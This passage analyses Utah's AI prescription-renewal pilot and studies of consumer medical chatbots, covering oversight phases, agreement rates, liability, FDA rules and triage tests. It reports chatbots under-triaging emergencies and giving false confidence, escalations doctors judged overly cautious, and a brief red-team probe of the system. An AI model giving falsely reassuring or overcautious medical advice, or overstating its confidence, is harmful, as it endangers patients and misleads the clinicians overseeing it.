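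The drug the state removed was probably flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state's AI office had proposed dropping it in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The office also proposed stricter rules for some of the drugs that stayed:

| Drug | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
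| Blood thinners such as apixaban | Questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about 90 days, and reviews twice a year with current lab results |
| Long-term prednisone | A doctor's visit at 60 days and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

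In these proposals, the office wants lab results for apixaban and chlorthalidone, both of which are on the list. That undercuts its argument in the same memo, where it describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine lab monitoring and concludes that requiring access to patients' full medical records would add little safety.

### Three phases

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
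| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Medical Economics reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug, but the agreement sets the number at 250 patients in total. The list has nine classes of drug, so a separate count for each would require 2,250 reviews. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, doctors would see an average of 1.3 patients per drug, or somewhat more if some patients renew several prescriptions. Many drugs might not come up at all.

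Phase one works like code review, because nothing takes effect until a doctor approves it. In phase two, a patient may already be taking the drug when the doctor finds a mistake. The doctor can tell her to stop, but can't undo the doses she has taken. This matters more the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, and the agreement sets no deadline for the review. Ruiz may have taken one pill or none if the doctor reviews her case the next morning, but she may have taken 21 if the review comes three weeks later.

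In phase three, most mistakes would reach patients without a doctor seeing them. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 renewals a month and ten are wrong. Doctors who check a random 5% have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If they check 10%, the chance is about 65%. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that human review in such trials becomes intermittent instead of continuous.

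The agreement also sets no minimum performance the AI must reach to gain more autonomy, though it lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The state has promised only that the system must show consistent safety first. Graduated autonomy works better if the state sets the passing score before it sees the results, because afterward it will be tempted to accept whatever score the system got.

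### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%.

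A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests out of 1,000 |
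|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated and the doctor found this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated and the doctor found this overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore disagreed with the AI's recommended renewals in about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%). If the AI had worked alone, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Not all of them were mistakes, since a doctor who asks for a lab result may approve the renewal once the result arrives.

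Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one covers 250 patients, so there were probably no more than a few hundred requests. If there were 250, the AI recommended 180 renewals, the first doctor questioned about 16 of them, and about five got neither doctor's approval. With a sample that size, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

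When the trial began, the state cited a much higher figure from Doctronic, which said its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The figure probably comes from a study that Doctronic included in its proposal to the state. The study, which both of the company's founders co-wrote, compared the AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, but its most likely diagnosis agreed in only 81%. The study was weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

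### What the agreement rate leaves out

The doctors who reviewed the AI's decisions worked with Doctronic, which benefits if the AI does well. They may have been honest, but a review by outside doctors would be stronger evidence.

The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If Ruiz never mentions her potassium supplements, the AI recommends renewal, the doctor sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as agreement. The state could test for this by having a doctor interview some patients separately and comparing the two sets of answers.

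The 97% figure is especially easy to misread because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an approval, but not the reverse. If two doctors each rejected 9% of renewals at random, 99.2% of renewals would still get approval from at least one of them.

Doctors sometimes disagree with each other, and the state reported in its slides for the board that they agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. This is a good reason not to expect 100% agreement, but it doesn't show that the AI's mistakes are no more harmful than a doctor's. An AI that is slightly too strict about allergy pills could have the same agreement rate as one that overlooks signs of internal bleeding.

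The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly argued in a letter to the medical board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It asked for independent studies of whether the system misses important problems or works worse for some groups of patients. It also warned that automation bias could lead reviewers to accept recommendations they would otherwise have questioned. Having doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer would reduce that risk.

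These percentages don't measure what happened to the patients. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic analyzed cases in which the AI and doctors disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the system's safeguards make harm to ordinary users much less likely.

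### The rule of three

If n independent cases have caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If each case has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Cases without serious harm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
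| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

At a rate of 1.2%, 120 patients would be seriously harmed in 10,000 cases. The true rate is probably far lower, because most of these drugs are fairly safe and the patients have taken them before, but the 250 cases add little evidence for this.

The rule also works only if somebody would notice the harm. A patient whose kidneys slowly get worse on the wrong drug may not find out for a year, and may never connect it to a renewal. The rule also gives a much weaker result for any one group of drugs. If 30 of the 250 patients took blood thinners, a harm rate of up to about 10% would remain plausible for them.

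In phase one, a clean record reflects the work of the AI and the doctors together, because doctors can stop a dangerous renewal before it harms anyone. The number of dangerous renewals they stopped would be a better guide to how the AI would do alone.

Doctronic can also change the system between phases. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have found many escalations too cautious. This could help patients, but it would weaken the evidence from phase one, just as an approval on GitHub means less if someone edits the code afterward. The three-phase agreement doesn't require Doctronic to return to phase one after such a change. The state, however, wrote in its data sheet that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

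### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

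The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the trial already met the usual standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one. It also pointed out that the board has only an advisory role, and objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its May meeting, with two members who hadn't signed it voting in favor.

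The state's reply is convincing about phase one, because if a doctor approves every renewal, patients are probably about as safe as they would be with an ordinary online clinic. But it doesn't apply to phases two and three, the phases most critics object to. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate doctor oversight put patients at risk. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, promised that doctors would be involved throughout, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), but in phase three that could mean checking one renewal in twenty.

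The board also describes refills as requiring more care than they often get in practice. According to the state's memo, clinics often have a covering doctor approve a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber, for 30 days or the amount they last dispensed. The fair comparison for the AI is therefore a busy doctor working through a list. But the office acknowledges in the memo that the comparison has limits, because pharmacists at least see the patient and missing records matter most in chronic illness.

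Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, raises the concern that AI renewals could remove a reason for patients to see their doctors, even if the AI made every decision correctly. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, and may then find something else, such as a lump or signs of depression. The agreement requires a visit after a limited number of refills but doesn't specify the number.

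The board's complaints changed the trial. By June, the state's list of improvements included clearer rules for certain drugs, stronger requirements on medical records and an outside check of Doctronic's data. The outside check also addresses one of Mello's criticisms, since no independent evaluation had been planned. The board discussed a joint working group with the AI office at its June meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), and the office later set one up.

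### A wrong renewal or a missed medicine

Refusing a renewal can also hurt people. In its memo, the state's AI office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and a finding that 22% of adults in Utah had no primary care provider. If those adults can't get a renewal from the AI, they may go several weeks without the drug while they wait for an appointment.

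Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, and that share includes people who can't afford the drug. Renewing a prescription in minutes doesn't help them, or people who have the pills at home and forget to take them.

Suppose that a wrong renewal is as likely to cause serious harm as a month without medicine, and that out of 1,000 requests the AI wrongly renews ten that a doctor would have stopped. The AI then does more good than harm only if it saves more than ten of those patients from a month without their drug. It probably would if most of them have no doctor, but it might not if most could have gotten the same renewal from their own doctor the next day.

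The balance also depends on the drug. Apixaban can be deadly for a patient with a bleeding ulcer, but stopping it can cause a stroke in a patient who needs it. Wrongly renewing or stopping an allergy pill usually doesn't matter much. This favors different rules for different drugs, as the state proposed, over a single level of autonomy for the whole list.

The trial is meant to measure whether patients take their medicines more regularly, but after three months the state had no robust evidence of benefits. It had planned most of those measurements for later phases. This order makes sense for safety, but it means the state has to decide whether to move to phase two without having measured the benefit.

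### Malpractice and insurance

Normally, a patient who is harmed by a careless prescription can sue the doctor who signed it. In phase three, though, the doctor named on the prescription may never have seen the case. Utah has agreed not to discipline Doctronic's doctors merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI made. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but doesn't settle who would be liable.

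In its original terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was higher. At $4 per renewal, the limit was $200 for nearly everyone. The state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the trial, because Doctronic was in effect exercising a doctor's judgment. By June, the state had listed updated terms among the trial's improvements.

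Doctronic also says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Insurance makes it more likely that a patient who wins a claim will get paid, because a young company might not have the money, but it doesn't help the patient win. Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't decided whether a company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. A patient would have to show that the AI fell below some standard of care, and it isn't clear whether that standard is a careful doctor, an average one or another AI. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision the AI makes, which should make it easier to prove what went wrong.

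### The FDA

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, could therefore try to stop the trial. It has signaled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That signal isn't an approval and doesn't show that the FDA has tested the AI or found it safe, and the agency could change its mind.

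The legal question is partly whether the AI is more like a doctor or a device, because states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices. State senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the waivers, said the partnership supports the principle of "doctor, not device". But a human doctor has to pass exams and work under supervision for years before practicing alone. One long-term model Utah is considering would require something similar of an AI. The FDA would evaluate its training, and the state would then monitor it during a "digital residency".

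### Phase two and the independent review

About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one and that the state had started an independent review of the results. Neither the start of phase two nor any findings from the review seem to have become public by early December.

The state may be waiting for the review, or Doctronic may not have reached 250 patients. If it had fewer than 250 after seven months, it was adding fewer than 36 a month, and at that rate the 1,000 patients in phase two would take more than two years. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 24, 2025, and could be extended once, by up to a year.

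By October, Utah's trials also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state had also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

It is also unclear how strict phase two will be. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of cases. With one renewal per patient, that sample would cover 100 cases. If none of the 100 were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still plausibly be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. If doctors reviewed all 1,000 and found none, that upper limit would fall to 0.3%.

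## Medical advice given directly to the public

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom at home, no professional sees the answer. In Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, by contrast, a pharmacist fills every prescription, and in the first phase a doctor approves it beforehand.

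A chatbot that only gives advice doesn't act for the patient the way an agent that buys tickets acts for a traveler, but it can still cause harm because the patient may follow the advice. Someone may stop taking a drug because a chatbot said it was causing their headache, or stay home with a heart attack because a chatbot said it was indigestion. Staying home leaves no receipt or pharmacy record that could alert anyone to the mistake.

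When an agent gives medical advice directly to a patient, the patient is the only person who reviews it. A traveler can check a booking against the date they asked for, and a programmer can run tests, but patients usually ask because they lack the knowledge to judge the answer.

### From an incomplete description to a late diagnosis

Suppose Tom Hale, 52, feels a sharp pain in his chest when he breathes in. He took a 12-hour flight three days ago, and his left calf has been sore since. Together, these suggest a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill. Hale doesn't know this, and he carried heavy boxes yesterday, so he asks a chatbot whether carrying them could have caused the pain.

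| When | What happens | What could have revealed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 p.m. | Hale mentions the boxes but not the flight or his calf | Questions from the chatbot about travel, leg pain and breathlessness |
| A minute later | The chatbot answers that he has probably strained a muscle, and suggests rest and ibuprofen | A doctor reading the conversation, but none does |
| Tuesday | The ibuprofen dulls the pain, so Hale concludes that the chatbot was right | Very little, since ibuprofen can ease the pain of a clot too |
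| Wednesday | He gets out of breath on the stairs and blames a bad night's sleep | A second question to the chatbot, or a worried relative |
| Thursday | He faints, and a hospital scan shows the clot | The scan |

The chatbot's mistake goes undetected for almost three days. Doctors can start treating the clot on Thursday, but they can't make up for the days of treatment Hale missed. Unless he complains, the chatbot's maker probably never learns about the mistake, so it won't appear in the company's error records.

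A Florida man has made a similar allegation against OpenAI. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he claims that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism that nearly killed him, and his lawsuit accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license. These are one side's claims, and the case is recent. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) identifies him as a pastor.

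### The Oxford study of chatbots and their users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people work out what is wrong and where to get care. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a pulmonary embolism. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

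The 1,298 participants were UK adults who took part between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
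|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Just under half | About 43% |

People using chatbots did worse than the control group at naming the condition, and about the same at deciding where to go. The control group's odds of naming it correctly were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The main text doesn't give the control group's exact score, but these odds imply a success rate of just under half.

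Information got lost in both directions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out something important, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, much as Hale asked only about the boxes.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but only about a third of users named one in their final answer. The models typically suggested two or three possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

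In one example, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. The second answer was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model. But only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, so the example also shows a user leaving out a detail that a good doctor would have asked about.

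The three models are now more than two years old, and newer ones are much better at medicine. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether such gains would help real users. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with members of the public using 2026 models, so the size of the gap today is unknown. AI models playing patients are a poor substitute for real people. In the Oxford study, these simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted how real people did.

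The participants were also acting. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully than a volunteer reading from a script, or might be too frightened to.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, or advice on how urgently someone needs care, for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

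The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as lab results. They ran each of the 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. Three doctors independently set the right level of urgency, using published guidelines. In half the cases, they accepted only one level.

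| Right answer | Responses | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 52% | – |

The widely reported 52% figure comes from only four cases and two conditions. The conditions were a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health flagged the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing lungs, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

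In an additional test, ChatGPT Health gave the right answer in all 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). Including these responses lowers the share of emergencies it missed from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the rate that real users face, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include.

ChatGPT Health also did well on the study's other case of chest pain, which came on during exertion and needed a doctor within two days. In the supplementary tables, it rated no heart case as less urgent than it was. So it might well have sent Hale to the hospital if he had mentioned the flight and his calf. The test can't show what happens when a patient leaves out such details.

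A relative who plays down the symptoms can also change the advice. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, 13% of responses shifted from the usual answer after such a comment, compared with 3% without one. Most of the shifted responses were still within the acceptable range.

The suicide safeguard was even less predictable. ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis hotline in all 16 responses when a patient described suicidal thoughts, but never when the same message also included normal lab results, which have no bearing on the danger.

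OpenAI objected that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). A spokesperson told Medical Economics that OpenAI built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access at the time. The objection is partly right, because the researchers told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters even if it would normally have asked a question first. But the Oxford study suggests that a conversation doesn't always bring out the missing facts, at least with older models.

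### A retest with different answer formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, changing the wording, the form of the answer, or both. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia. The table shows how often the models rated the four emergency cases as less urgent than the original doctors had.

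| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation and a confidence rating | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |

The free-text answers were better than these numbers indicate. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two AI judges had to assign each answer one of four letters, and they often chose the one for "within 24 to 48 hours". In about 60% of all free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

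The right answer was also open to dispute. The asthma case produced most of the original misses, but the doctor who audited the retest didn't think that patient clearly needed the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore reject the 52% figure as an estimate of how ChatGPT performs in real use. They also corrected an earlier version of their paper, which had suggested that natural conversation restores the models' performance, because the retest on the original cases didn't support this.

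The retest weakens the claim that chatbots miss half of all emergencies, but it doesn't show that they are safe. A conditional answer protects a patient who owns a ketone meter, reads to the end and follows the instructions, but it gives much less protection to someone who stops at "this may be mild".

Newer models seem to do better, though the tests aren't directly comparable. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. OpenAI has since released stronger models. In June, it reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that its free model had become better at recognizing urgent problems and asking for context. OpenAI's own measurements also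 showed a 71% drop in the rate of incorrect health statements over two months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*.

In July OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to users across the United States and let them connect their medical records and Apple Health data (OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026)). This data could supply some of the details people leave out when they type. Records would show that a patient had surgery last month, which raises the risk of a clot, but probably not that Hale took a long flight, which also raises it, or that his calf hurts.

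Patients can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to judge whether it is wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 answers that underrated a psychiatric emergency, and the chatbots gave high confidence ratings for all 23. They gave high ratings for 96% of all answers, so a patient would learn almost nothing from the ratings.

### Missed emergencies and needless referrals

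A person with an emergency can die or suffer permanent damage if a chatbot fails to send them to the hospital. Sending someone who would have been fine at home usually results in a lost afternoon, a bill and some worry.

Suppose one missed emergency is as bad as 250 needless trips to the emergency department. If more than about 1 in 250 people with a given set of symptoms has an emergency, a chatbot should then send all of them there. Chest pain with breathlessness easily meets that standard, but a mild sore throat doesn't. Most of the people a chatbot sends under this rule won't have an emergency, which will lower its accuracy score.

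Even a low rate of needless referrals matters when so many people ask for medical advice. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If 1% of them booked an appointment they didn't need, doctors would have 2.3 million extra visits a week, and some sick people would wait longer. The bill for a needless emergency department visit can also be a serious loss for someone without insurance. People who have gone to the hospital for nothing may ignore later warnings, much as users stop reading confirmation requests.

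ChatGPT Health was sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough, so more caution across the board wouldn't have fixed it. When patients could safely stay home, it never sent them to the emergency department, but it often recommended a doctor's appointment. It recommended one 95% of the time when these patients gave only their symptoms, and 34% of the time when they also gave measurements. Most people at home have no lab results, so the 95% figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

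### Advising clinicians in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) is a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. It examines AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians instead of patients. AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit and marks possible problems in green, yellow or red. The clinician decides whether to change the diagnosis or treatment.

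The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. Independent doctors reviewed the records for clinical mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The evidence on patients' health is much weaker. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The avoided errors may still have mattered. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better even if their treatment isn't ideal, so a study needs very many patients to detect a benefit for the few who wouldn't.

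AI Consult checks a clinician's work, but a patient using a chatbot at home has to check the chatbot's advice. A clinician who sees a red warning about a possible clot can measure the patient's oxygen, examine the calf and ask about travel, and can also recognize a false alarm. If AI Consult misses the clot, the clinician might still catch it, as they might have without the tool.

Having a clinician in the room wasn't enough by itself. Penda had earlier used fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of patients, and then an early AI version that needed more work to avoid alert fatigue. OpenAI helped run the study and benefits from a good result, but outside doctors rated the errors, which makes the study somewhat more credible.

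### The FDA's rules for decision-support software

US law makes a similar distinction between advising professionals and advising patients. Software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment can count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates, but Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption requires, among other things, that the professional can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and doesn't rely primarily on the software.

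To meet this condition, the software must show which patient information it used, where its medical knowledge comes from, and how its method works. For example, a program might recommend a scan for a clot and cite a recent flight, a swollen calf and a clinical guideline, all of which a doctor can check. If the program displayed only "clot risk: high", the doctor could not review how it reached that result.

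The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of options, but the FDA now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

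The FDA is still strict about urgent decisions. It says a professional may not be able to review the basis of a recommendation properly when time is critical, though the law firm Covington (2026) points out that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical". This fits the concern about automation bias, because a nurse with two minutes to decide is more likely to accept the software's recommendation. A program that tells nurses which patients with chest pain need immediate treatment would therefore probably count as a medical device.

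The exemption doesn't apply to software for patients, who generally can't evaluate the medical reasoning even if the software explains it. Software that gives decision support directly to patients or caregivers generally remains a regulated device, according to DocNotes (2026), a medical blog. But Covington notes that the new guidance doesn't address such tools, so it does little to clarify how the rules apply to a general chatbot that answers questions about both chest pain and recipes.

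Makers of wellness products can stay outside the medical device rules if they avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment, according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A disclaimer may therefore help a company legally, but Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use these chatbots for triage whatever the disclaimer says. They suggest that consumer health AI may need safety testing before release, as medical devices do.

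A hospital program that advises a nurse about chest pain may need the FDA's permission, while a chatbot that gives the same advice to a person at home may not need it, even though the nurse is far more likely to notice a mistake.

### What the patient would have done otherwise

The best argument for letting everyone use these chatbots is that many people have no doctor to ask. About 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and people who live more than 30 minutes from a hospital send it about 580,000 health messages a week, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Without a chatbot, someone with a symptom at 2 a.m. may search online, ask a relative or go without advice.

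Some people have probably benefited a lot. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may have helped save a man having a stroke* describes a family who credit ChatGPT with the decision to get help for their father. The Oxford study is better evidence than one family's story because it compared people using 2024 models with a control group who did what they would normally do. It found no clear difference in where the two groups sought care. Today's models could well do better. The result is also weaker evidence about people with worse alternatives, because all the participants had internet access and a free health service.

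The effect of a chatbot's medical advice depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people with real emergencies ask a chatbot what to do, and 600 of them would have gone to the hospital without it. The chatbot gives the right advice to 80% of those 600 and 80% of the other 400, and everyone follows the advice they get.

| | Told to go | Told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Would have gone anyway (600) | 480 | 120 |
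| Would have stayed home (400) | 320 | 80 |

With the chatbot, 800 out of 1,000 people with an emergency go to the hospital, instead of 600. It misses one emergency in five, but it helps 320 people and harms 120. If it gave the right advice only half the time, 500 people would go, and the group would have been better off without it. To do more good than harm, it has to be right more than 60% of the time, because 60% of people would have gone anyway.

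That share is probably lower among people who ask a chatbot than among all people with emergencies, because those who are sure they need help tend to call an ambulance. This favors giving people access to the chatbot. But someone who was about to call a doctor and asks the chatbot first has more to lose from false reassurance.

The 120 people matter even if the average improves, and a chatbot can avoid harming many of them without refusing to answer. For chest pain, shortness of breath and a few other symptoms, it could always recommend immediate care and never tell people that they can safely wait. In the example, the 320 would still benefit and nobody would lose the care they were about to seek, but more people would go to the hospital needlessly. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which covers the ChatGPT Health study, similarly recommends that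 patients seek care directly for symptoms like these, but says people need not give up AI health tools.

The case for public access to chatbots is much stronger for lower-stakes questions. Chatbots can summarize test results and help patients prepare questions for a doctor, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. If a chatbot suggests a pointless question, the doctor can correct the misunderstanding before the patient acts on it.
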